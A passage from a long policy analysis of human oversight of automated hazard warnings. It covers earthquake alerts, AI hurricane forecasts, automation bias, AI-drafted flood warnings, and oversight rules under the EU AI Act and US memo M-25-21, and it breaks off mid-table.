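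The official explanation changed during the investigation. On the day of the alert, officials said at least four stations had detected ground motion, and an operations manager suggested that something "out in the field" had triggered the system, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. The following week, Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a part. A scientist at Berkeley, whose seismology laboratory helps run ShakeAlert, told Graff that this station had caused data transmission problems and that the software should have discarded the bad data.

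On 10 December, five members of Congress asked USGS what had caused the readings, how the system checks anomalous data before alerting the public, what the criteria are for issuing an alert, and whether the agency was considering further checks (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). USGS published an account on 13 January 2026 that explained the five readings but did not describe the checks that failed, saying only that the existing safeguards "proved insufficient".

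The first change was to disconnect some Nevada stations temporarily so that they couldn't cause another false alarm during the investigation. In January, USGS was still working on changes to how its software recognizes false readings, and called its analysis preliminary. A permanent fix has to make the system better at rejecting bad data without slowing it down much, which is difficult when a real warning may leave only two seconds.

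In March 2026, USGS's automated detection system listed several nonexistent earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in and off northern California. SFist called it the second false alarm in four months, but the listings set off no loud alarms on phones, so they should not count as a second false ShakeAlert warning to the public. They do show that automatic detection can produce other kinds of errors.

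A real earthquake can also produce a warning that covers too large an area. In June 2026, ShakeAlert overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and people in Reno, more than 180 miles away, received an alert. In Palma's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026), Rowe said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. She is working with USGS on a plan to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada, which would need more seismic stations there. The plan is to go to Congress with a funding request for fiscal year 2028, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026).

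### What a person could have changed

A person approving alerts in Türkiye would have seen an estimate of magnitude 4.9 and had no reason to order a louder warning. The useful time to intervene was before the earthquake. Engineers already knew that early warning programs tend to underestimate very large earthquakes, because the first few seconds of data do not show how far the fault will break. They could have tested the system on simulated phone readings from earlier large earthquakes and made the loud alert easier to trigger if the estimates were too low.

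Google had another chance to intervene in the nine hours before the second earthquake. By then the first was known to have been enormous, and Google could have compared its real magnitude with the system's estimate. If a procedure had been ready, engineers could have lowered the threshold for Take Action alerts across the region. This would have triggered many loud alerts for harmless aftershocks, and changing live software in a hurry is risky, but people in damaged buildings might well have accepted some needless alarms.

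In Nevada, by contrast, a reviewer could have stopped the false alarm, since the staff on watch recognized it as soon as they checked the data. But review would also have delayed the more than 170 genuine alerts that ShakeAlert had delivered since 2019. People need these warnings within seconds, so preventing the system's first alert for a nonexistent earthquake would hardly justify the delay. It would have been better to find the shared communications link in advance and count the stations behind it as one, or to disconnect a station when its power supply began to fail.

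False alarms can cause harm. The April 2025 earthquake injured at least 359 people in Istanbul, most of them through panic rather than building damage. Mousavi and colleagues could not tell from their survey how the alerts affected panic. But a false alert can also send people running down the stairs, which is one reason not to lower every threshold as far as possible.

### Whether thresholds set in advance count as oversight

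Nobody oversees an individual earthquake alert, because it reaches phones before anyone could reject it. Adding an approval button would not help, because an operator with two seconds to press it would approve almost everything, and the public would think a person had checked the warning.

A person can oversee the rule that produces the alerts, and the choice of threshold matters greatly. Marcou and colleagues replayed the seismometer recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake through EPIC and simulated the delivery of alerts to phones. EPIC never estimated the magnitude at more than 6.7, but with a low threshold that would have been enough to warn most people in danger.

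| Alert where the expected intensity is at least | Warning for Antakya, where shaking exceeded intensity 9 | People at intensity 7 who get no alert | People at intensity 5 who get no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 35 seconds | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4 | About 35 seconds | Almost none | More than 80% |
| 5 | None | 52% | All |

The simulation covers one earthquake in a region with many seismometers, so the percentages will not hold everywhere. Still, the table would help an authority understand the consequences of its choice. A threshold of 5 would have left Antakya without a warning, though it sounds reasonable because weaker shaking does little harm. Google uses the same level for its Take Action alerts, though its program estimates magnitude differently. A threshold of 3 would protect nearly everyone at risk, but it would also send more alerts for small earthquakes that many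 people never feel, and people might start to ignore the alerts.

Approving only the threshold would not have prevented either failure, because in both cases the software applied its threshold correctly to a wrong magnitude. "Send a loud alert at intensity 5" means in practice "send it when the program estimates intensity 5", so the approver has to know how wrong that estimate can be. Approving a threshold in advance provides little oversight without evidence of the possible error, which should include replays of very large earthquakes and tests with corrupted data from stations that share equipment.

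The approver also has to learn how the rule performs and be able to change it. ShakeAlert meets this condition fairly well. After the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, people in Los Angeles complained that they had felt light shaking but received no alert, and the alert thresholds were lowered. After the false alarm in Nevada, staff disconnected stations, elected representatives demanded an explanation, and USGS published one within six weeks. The safeguards had failed, but people outside the agency could see this and press for changes.

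Google's system has less outside oversight. The company sets the thresholds itself and sends alerts directly to phones in 98 countries, most of which have no comparable system. It describes the service as a supplement to official warnings. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC he worried that some countries might decide they don't need their own system because Google already provides one. Allen Husker, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, told TechSpot that independent access to Google's data and algorithms would build confidence in them. When the Türkiye figures came out in 2025, Google had still released nothing about how its alerts performed in that year's Myanmar earthquake.

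Before telling its citizens to rely on the alerts, a government could ask Google for that record, a replay of the country's worst past earthquakes at several thresholds, and a promise to report serious failures within weeks. If officials could then have a threshold changed or the alerts switched off, advance approval would count as oversight of the system, even though no one would be checking each alert.

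## Whether human review improves AI forecasts and alerts

People have far more time to check a model's predictions for a hurricane than for an earthquake, so if human review can improve AI forecasts, it should improve hurricane forecasts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) release an official forecast for each storm every six hours, three hours after the start of each forecast cycle, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

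A reviewer needs information that the model lacks, time to use it, the skill to recognize a mistake and the authority to reject the output. The staff who recognized that the Nevada earthquake alert was false had the data and the skill, but the alert had already reached people's phones. An officer who needs a director's permission to reject a draft will probably let some doubtful drafts through, even with plenty of time.

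Weaknesses in these conditions compound one another. Suppose an officer reads 70% of drafts carefully, recognizes 60% of the errors in those, and feels free to reject 80% of the drafts they recognize as wrong. The officer then stops about 34% of the errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8). The earlier calculation of when review is worth the delay was based on a reviewer who stops 80% of false alarms.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

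NHC began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate of them for storm tracks. DeepMind runs its model many times for each storm, and NHC evaluates the average of the runs. Forecasters see this average alongside physics-based models, statistical models and weighted combinations of several models, then write their own forecast.

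In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett defended the role of forecasters. He said the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast", and that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* reported his remarks in February 2026, about a month before NHC published its verification figures for 2025.

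Those figures contradict him on storm tracks. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Forecast for | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
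| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic, and 27% smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic slight, which is fair at 12 hours but not at three days. The official forecast was clearly more accurate only at five days in the Atlantic, where the comparison covers just 59 forecasts.

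The forecasters' contribution depends on the model they are compared with. In the Atlantic, the official three-day forecast was 47 miles more accurate than the GFS, the National Weather Service's main physics-based model, but 15 miles less accurate than DeepMind's model.

Picking the best of a dozen models is easier after the season than during it. In 2025 the AI models were also new to the forecasters, and some models' forecasts did not reliably arrive in time. But DeepMind's model still led in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for storms up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. These results come mostly from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, according to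 WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*. In 2026 NHC added the DeepMind model to some of the combined forecasts its staff consult.

AI guidance may still have improved the official forecasts. NHC measures skill as 100 × (*b* − *f*)/*b*, where *f* is the forecast's error and *b* is the error of a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent motion. At three days in the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's error in 2025 was 54.3 miles and the baseline's was 222.7 miles, which gives a skill of 75.6%. The average skill for the previous five years was 68.5%, so forecasts improved even after allowing for somewhat easier storms. However, official Atlantic track forecasts had already set accuracy records at every lead time the year before NHC adopted the new models (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane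 Season*), so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

Forecasters did better on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. Their eastern Pacific forecasts in 2025 were between 0.7 and 2.7 knots more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time, and in the Atlantic the two never differed in accuracy by more than 1.5 knots. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters also detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did. Rapid intensification is an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and it can leave a coast preparing for a much weaker storm than the one that arrives. The forecasters' better detection record is probably the best evidence of their value, though AI models were in use for only the last of those three seasons. Forecasters also make serious mistakes about rapid intensification, as in 2025, when they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen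 before it struck southern Mexico.

Forecasters may have done better on intensity partly because they used information that the models did not. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. Specialists also know the faults of particular models. The AI model from the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms, according to Local 10. Specialists could therefore use the model's track forecast and ignore its winds. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the previous year's storms, so forecasters have to keep their knowledge of each model up to date.

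Official forecasts also change less from one cycle to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track shifted erratically while the official one moved gradually east. DeepMind had the smaller average error for the storm, yet Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A steady forecast helps an official who must decide whether to evacuate an island, because the official can't reverse that decision every six hours. But software can also steady a forecast by averaging a model's last few runs. To show that forecasters do more than smooth the output, NHC would have to compare their forecasts with such an average.

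Experts therefore seem to help with forecasting hurricane intensity and keeping forecasts steady, but much less with predicting a storm's track two to four days ahead. Experts have been involved in every hurricane season, so the verification figures can't be used to test Hogsett's larger claim that lives would be at greater risk without them.

### Experiments with severe-storm forecasters

Tornadoes, hail and damaging winds develop faster than hurricanes, and one forecaster may have to follow several storms at once. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four years of experiments with National Weather Service forecasters at a US government testbed. Software outlined each storm as an "object" and estimated how likely it was to cause a hazard. The forecasters used this guidance at four levels of automation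 to issue warnings that included probabilities. Gregg, in a student paper on the same programme, adds that they worked during real weather events and could compare the software's output with radar data.

The forecasters finished the task in time and could concentrate on explaining the threat and their confidence in it, which emergency managers had said they needed. Karstens and colleagues report that the forecasters also used the software's first-guess probabilities more each year as the tool improved. The division of labour was workable, but greater use of the guidance does not show whether human review improved the forecasts, because use would also rise if forecasters had stopped questioning the software. To measure the effect of review, a testbed can save the software's first probability and the forecaster's final one for every storm, and score both against what happened.

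In a student paper, McCloskey cites a study by Loken and colleagues (2020) of random forests, a form of machine learning that combines the results of many decision trees. Over many cases, the random forests' hail probabilities for the day ahead were at least as good as those of human forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center. McCloskey suggests that forecasters can add value by considering variables the model doesn't include, and notes that machine learning has difficulty with conditions beyond its training data.

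If human review helps most in unusual cases, forecasters may do better by leaving ordinary forecasts alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 track forecasts, a forecaster's changes add 2 miles of error to each of 95 forecasts and remove 100 miles from each of the other five, where an aircraft has found something the model missed. Together the changes reduce the average error by 3.1 miles, but changing only those five would reduce it by 5 miles. An office could get some of this benefit by asking forecasters to record the evidence for each departure from the best model.

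### Automation bias and the faulty robot

A reviewer who has seen a system be right 200 times has good reason to trust it again. That trust becomes automation bias when the reviewer doesn't adjust it to new evidence, as when a duty officer sends a draft alert that contradicts the river gauge on the next screen.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged fire. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participant had entered through. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most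 people still did not leave the way they had come.

The sample was small. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment tested trust in a machine and not the quality of an AI. The participants had volunteered for a robot study and may have assumed the researchers would keep them safe. Following the robot was also not obviously dangerous in the main experiment. A trained flood officer with independent readings should be harder to mislead. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that people will stop trusting a system just because they have seen it make a mistake.

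The broader research has similar limits. Domfeh and Dancy, of Pennsylvania State University, reviewed 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters. They sorted the uses into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. They warn of over-reliance on AI and call for more trials in real deployments because many of the systems have been tested only in narrow settings.

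Some studies in the review tried to reduce automation bias. In one, people were more likely to reject an AI's wrong predictions when they had extra seconds to decide. The researchers then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This method would protect people least when a model is confident but wrong, as may happen in an extreme flood. Another study found that explanations raised people's confidence but sometimes misled them.

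A simpler protection is to ask forecasters for their own estimate before they see the model's. This also leaves a record of what they would have done without the AI. It takes longer, so an office might reserve it for the most serious decisions.

### An AI that beat 61 people

One study appears to be evidence against human review altogether. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report that an AI decision-maker was 38.93% more accurate than human operators, relative to the operators' score. The AI made 88% of its decisions correctly and the operators 63.34%, a difference of about 25 percentage points.

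The "operators" were 12 people with a role in disaster management, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts, and 52 of them were Indian. The 12 with a professional role scored 65.2% and the victims 65.8%, so the test probably made little use of what professionals know.

Participants worked through scenarios on a website, each with up to five steps. They judged whether a tweet and its photograph were informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian need or effort the post showed, and how severe the damage was in a photograph, a satellite image and a drone image. They did not decide whether to issue a warning or where to send an ambulance. They earned one point for a correct answer, lost five for a wrong one, and lost one for requesting more data.

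The comparison also favoured the AI. It received confidence scores from image and text classifiers that the researchers had trained on the same collections of labelled data, while the people saw only the posts and pictures. The researchers labelled minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" to buildings in drone images. A classifier can learn this convention from thousands of examples, but a person using common sense may get it wrong. In the AI's version of the task, a request for more data brought up a different post or image, whereas an official who asks for more information in an emergency wants more detail about the same place.

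Several of the results that Dcruz and colleagues report are inconsistent with each other. They report that the AI earned the maximum of five points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but that it averaged 1.4 points. Even if it had earned the minimum of minus five in all the other scenarios, its average would have been about 4.6.

Their claim that the AI was 60.94% more stable than a simpler method is also doubtful. The simpler method always picks the classifier's top answer and was right 82% of the time. The researchers measured stability by the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores. For single answers that are right 82% of the time, this is √(0.82 × 0.18) = 0.38, matching the figure they give for the simpler method. The same formula gives about 0.32 for an AI that is right 88% of the time, but averaging five independent answers per scenario would reduce that to roughly 0.15, the figure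 they give for their AI. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from averaging the AI's results but not the simpler method's.

Average accuracy also does not show errors that would matter to a rescue team. The drone image classifier found only 47% of the examples with destroyed buildings, and the social media classifier found 51% of the posts about affected people.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that software can sort large numbers of posts and pictures better than unaided people can, which could save an emergency office a lot of time. The experiment didn't test whether human review improves the AI's answers, because no participants could see those answers and correct them.

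### Alerts that AI drafts

Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. A county emergency manager published a graphic of where the storm might threaten the Alabama coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind. Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, told the news site Grist that he had made the graphic with an AI chatbot and that it was meteorologically inaccurate. Her account came second-hand from a meteorologist, and it is unclear whether anyone acted on the graphic.

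The manager requested the graphic and chose to publish it. He had the authority to refuse it but apparently lacked the expertise to see that it was wrong. Requiring human approval would have changed nothing, since he had already approved it. A forecaster at the local weather office could have caught the mistake.

Alerts written without AI are often poor too. After a wildfire in California in 2017, heavy rain threatened the town of Montecito with mudslides. Santa Barbara County told people in its voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be prepared to leave, when most of them should have left immediately. The mudslide killed 23 people. A drafting tool therefore only has to write better alerts than a hurried official would, not perfect ones.

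Grist obtained an example of such a tool's output. A New Mexico county's alert about flooding on the San Juan River had misspelled "breached" and did not name the sender or give the flood's location. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, ran the alert through software from the company EM1. The new version named the county, told people to go to higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through the water. Sutton considered it far better, but she is not fully independent, because EM1 used her research to train its model.

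An official still had to fill in the revised alert's blanks for the location of the flood, the evacuation area and the source of updates. The original also listed recreational vehicles among those the park could take, but the revision mentioned only people and pets. Someone living in a motorhome might need to know that the park could take it. A reviewer who checked only whether the new text read well would probably have missed the omission, so the software should highlight every fact it adds or removes.

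About 100 public agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none yet uses it to automate extreme weather alerts. Unofficial use of AI is harder to control. Most emergency agencies do not let staff use generative AI, yet experts told Grist that many employees already write messages with chatbots, sometimes through personal accounts. Their agencies can't test those tools or trace errors to them. It would be safer for agencies to approve a tool that keeps a record than to rely on a ban that employees ignore.

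England's flood duty officers have an official tool, Intersec's drafting assistant, which the company claims saves them minutes on each warning. If so, some of the time saved may be time in which officers would have caught errors. An officer who writes a warning has to look up the river level and choose the streets, and may notice that the two don't match. With a finished draft, the officer has to make that check separately. The send button could stay disabled until the officer confirms the area on a map and the latest gauge reading.

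The Environment Agency could test whether the officers' review works by comparing errors in warnings written with and without the assistant. The share of drafts that officers change would be a poor measure, because a low share could mean either that the drafts are good or that officers don't read them.

### Where approval becomes a formality

How much review an output needs depends on what the reviewer can add to it.

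| Output | What a reviewer can add | Suitable form of review |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane track two to four days ahead | Little, on average, beyond the best AI model | Change it only for a recorded reason |
| Hurricane intensity | Live observations and knowledge of each model's faults | Full review by a specialist |
| Thousands of sorted posts and images | Little on routine items | Check samples and uncertain cases |
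| Text of a flood warning | Current facts about streets, roads and shelters | Confirm each fact separately |
| Weather graphic made by a non-specialist | Expertise that its maker lacks | Send it to a meteorologist |
| First earthquake alert | Nothing in the time available | Test the system and its thresholds beforehand |

Officers are most likely to approve drafts as a formality when there are many drafts and few errors. Suppose a drafting tool makes a serious mistake in one warning out of 100, and an officer handles 40 warnings on a bad night. On about two-thirds of such nights, all 40 drafts are correct and the officer should approve every one. The officer's record then looks the same whether or not they read the drafts. Reading them properly at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which the officer may not have during a flood.

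An office can measure how well its officers catch errors in AI-drafted alerts by running exercises with planted errors. It might give them a realistic batch of drafts, some with the wrong street or an old river level, and count how many of the errors they catch. The drafts should stay off the live network and carry the Common Alerting Protocol's "Exercise" status in case one is sent by mistake. The workload should match that of a real flood, since people read more carefully when they have only a few drafts.

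An officer who catches 18 of 20 errors planted in draft warnings is a safeguard, but one who catches only five is mostly adding delay and may also be losing the ability to write a warning unaided. If officers miss most of the errors, the office could give each of them fewer drafts or have software check the facts first. If the results do not improve, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, even if the law still requires their signature.

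## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

An officer's signature on a draft alert may be a legal requirement or only an office rule. In the European Union, whether the law requires it depends largely on what the system's maker intends the system to do. Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk. The Act does not bind England's flood service, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

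### Emergency systems under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. It also covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Public hazard forecasting is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a forecasting system under the emergency heading only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. The table compares examples from that draft with examples from *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the Commission's help desk for the Act.

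| System | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | High-risk | It classifies calls |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not listed | The call-taker still does the classifying |
| Models how a wildfire may spread | Not listed | It has no link to dispatch |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | It shapes the dispatch decision |
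| Helps to plan where crews should wait before a likely flood, subject to a commander's confirmation | Listed but exempt | It only prepares a human assessment |
| Connects water levels to the control of locks, to protect road traffic | High-risk | It directly protects infrastructure |
| Warns a power-grid operator of a likely outage | Not listed | It only informs the operator |

A maker cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose, and the wildfire system that recommends where to send staff is high-risk even though people make the final decision. Human involvement can still help show that a system's task is only preparatory, as with the crews waiting for a flood. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that makes a specific recommendation cannot count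 as preparatory under the draft.

Annex III covers dispatch but does not mention public warnings. This is an odd limit, because mistaken evacuations and missed warnings can do as much harm as a misdirected fire engine. A model that recommends sending two fire engines to a wildfire is high-risk, but one that drafts a message telling 2,000 people to leave their homes may not be. An AI system that sends earthquake alerts straight to phones would also seem to fall outside the list, since it does not dispatch responders.

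The Commission's reading is also provisional. The companion volume, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

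### What Articles 14 and 26 ask, and from when

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

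Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

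Neither article requires a person to approve every output. A high-risk system could act on its own if someone competent were watching it and could stop it, which would allow automatic action on hazards that develop within seconds. The articles also don't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Unless an agency tests its overseer with planted errors, it could appoint a trained officer, give them a stop button, and still have someone who misses most mistakes. Six months of logs is a short record for a flood service because it may not reach back to the previous flood season.

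These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products, and some such products themselves | 2 August 2028 |
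| Systems for public authorities that were already in service when the duties began | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to emergency services because they are largely public and keep software for years. A dispatch model that a fire service puts into use in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the Act's oversight duties applied to it.

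The same regulation relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organizations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter because it requires overseers to be competent, so an online course could satisfy the general duty but not be enough for someone overseeing a dispatch system.

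### The rules for US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21. Its author, Russell Vought, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum replaced guidance from 2024 and was apparently still in force in 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists described it as having superseded the earlier version.

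Vought's guidance applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions of emergency services, though an agency can argue otherwise in writing. As in the EU, a system can fall into the class whether or not a person oversees it.

Agencies that use high-impact AI have seven minimum duties. They must:

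- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop it;
- monitor how it performs;
- train its operators;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer human review and appeals to people harmed by its decisions, when appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

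Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. "Safely" matters for emergency services because switching off a dispatch model during a wildfire could do more harm than leaving it on.

Vought accepts that requiring human approval would be impracticable where an automatic safety mechanism has to prevent harm immediately, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who answers for it. The same approach would suit earthquake warnings.

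The memorandum has several gaps. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the seven duties if fulfilling it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should let people opt out of a pilot when possible, but people who live beside a river can hardly avoid the effects of a bad flood warning.

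The definitions also leave out some important systems. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI, which probably excludes the conventional program behind the false earthquake alert in Nevada. The National Hurricane Center could argue that DeepMind's model is not a "principal basis" for its forecasts, because forecasters consult many models. That argument will weaken as the model improves and forecasters follow it more closely.

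M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. It covers the National Weather Service but not the counties and states that order most evacuations, so a county that buys an evacuation model has to look elsewhere for guidance.

One possible source is the AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE) Initiative, which the Markle Foundation leads with Aspen Digital and the research institute RAND. The Markle Foundation (2026) released its report in August and called it the first guidance on responsible AI across disaster preparedness, response and recovery. Aspen Digital studied where emergency managers think AI would help, what prevents them from adopting it, and what they need to keep people involved in decisions. RAND examined the products on the market and the conditions for adopting them.

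The AIDE report recommends a summit, an education programme, a playbook, pilots that build agencies' capacity, more research, and an alliance of organizations. These are plans for the initiative's next phase, and no agency has to follow them. The playbook could be most useful to a county, especially if it included a test a small office could run on a vendor's product before buying it.

### Where Europe's science advisers want people in control

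The Commission's emergency response centre asked its scientific advisers which crisis tasks suit AI. SAPEA, a group of European science academies, answered in December 2025 with an evidence review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). A small team of experts wrote the review in less than six months, so its coverage of the research is targeted rather than exhaustive.

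SAPEA concludes that AI does best at standardized tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. These tasks include environmental monitoring, early warning, sorting social media posts, and assessing damage from satellite images. AI is not yet well suited to unfamiliar situations, highly variable contexts, or decisions that involve moral choices and trade-offs.

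SAPEA wants people to supply the local context, interpret anything the AI flags as abnormal, and check that the system is still pursuing the goal they intended. An evacuation during an extreme flood calls for all three.

Some inputs to an evacuation model have no objectively correct value. SAPEA cites research in Burkina Faso that mapped the most vulnerable communities using two methods, the theory-based INFORM index and an index with statistically derived weights. The maps differed starkly even though both methods used the same data. No instrument measures vulnerability, so officials cannot check such maps the way a rescue service can check a flood forecast against the river, and they must choose between them and defend their choice.

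According to the review, a model's past accuracy may not last, because climate change alters the patterns it has learned and the response to one crisis can change the data for the next. Current models may also be most overconfident when conditions have shifted. SAPEA therefore wants systems to report calibrated uncertainty, so that users can recognize when conditions differ from those the model learned from. It also suggests combining AI with other kinds of model, because they tend to fail in different ways.

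For testing, SAPEA proposes shared benchmarks and a platform where crisis services can compare experience. It declined to give tools general maturity scores, because a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different sensors, records and hydrology. A tool with a top grade in ITU's catalogue of AI tools therefore still needs to be tested on the buyer's own river.

SAPEA's other policy options for the Commission, which are not binding, include adding AI literacy to crisis training and clarifying who is legally responsible when public bodies and companies work together or across borders. Seven months later, the EU weakened its general AI literacy duty, which leaves more of the training to each emergency service.

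### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. He also argued that the rules do harm, because they reassure agencies that flawed systems are safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when those systems fail.

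The hypothetical officer in the previous section, who stopped about 34% of a drafting tool's errors, shows how this could happen. If the tool made 100 serious errors over several years, about 66 would reach the public, each with an officer's recorded approval. The agency could discipline an officer each time without reviewing its decision to buy the tool.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

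The strongest reply is that no institution can foresee everything that will go wrong during a flood. If a lorry knocks out a river gauge months after a council has approved a well-tested model, only someone on duty can notice. Without the right to reject the model's output, that person could not stop the resulting mistake. Specialists also improve some AI forecasts, such as those of hurricane intensity, so Green's claim about human ability does not hold for every task. The newer rules also add safeguards beyond the reviewer. Before a system goes into use, M-25-21 requires tests, an independent review and the signature of a named official who accepts the risk.

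This reply justifies keeping a person on duty, but it does not show that the person's approval makes a poor system acceptable. Green is right about that, and his objection partly applies to the Commission's draft guidelines. Under the guidelines, an approval button does not take a system off the high-risk list, yet in the example of crews waiting for a flood, the commander's confirmation is part of the reason for the exemption. A commander who confirmed every plan without reading it would satisfy the wording. Such an exemption would be better if it depended on evidence that commanders find and correct bad plans.

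### A flood service buys an evacuation model

Suppose Millbrook is in an EU country and its regional flood service buys a model that recommends which streets to evacuate and where to send rescue boats. Recommending where to send boats makes the model high-risk under the European Commission's draft, because it influences the dispatch of responders. If the model recommended only which streets to evacuate, its classification would be less clear. The Commission suggests that organizations carrying out evacuations may count as emergency first response services, so a recommendation sent to them looks much like dispatch. The service would be wise to treat the model as high-risk in either case.

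If the model goes into service in spring 2027, the Act's duties might not apply to it until August 2030, so the service should write those duties into the contract while it still has some power over the vendor. The table shows who needs to be able to do what, assuming national law lets the mayor order an evacuation.

| Person or body | Must be able to | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
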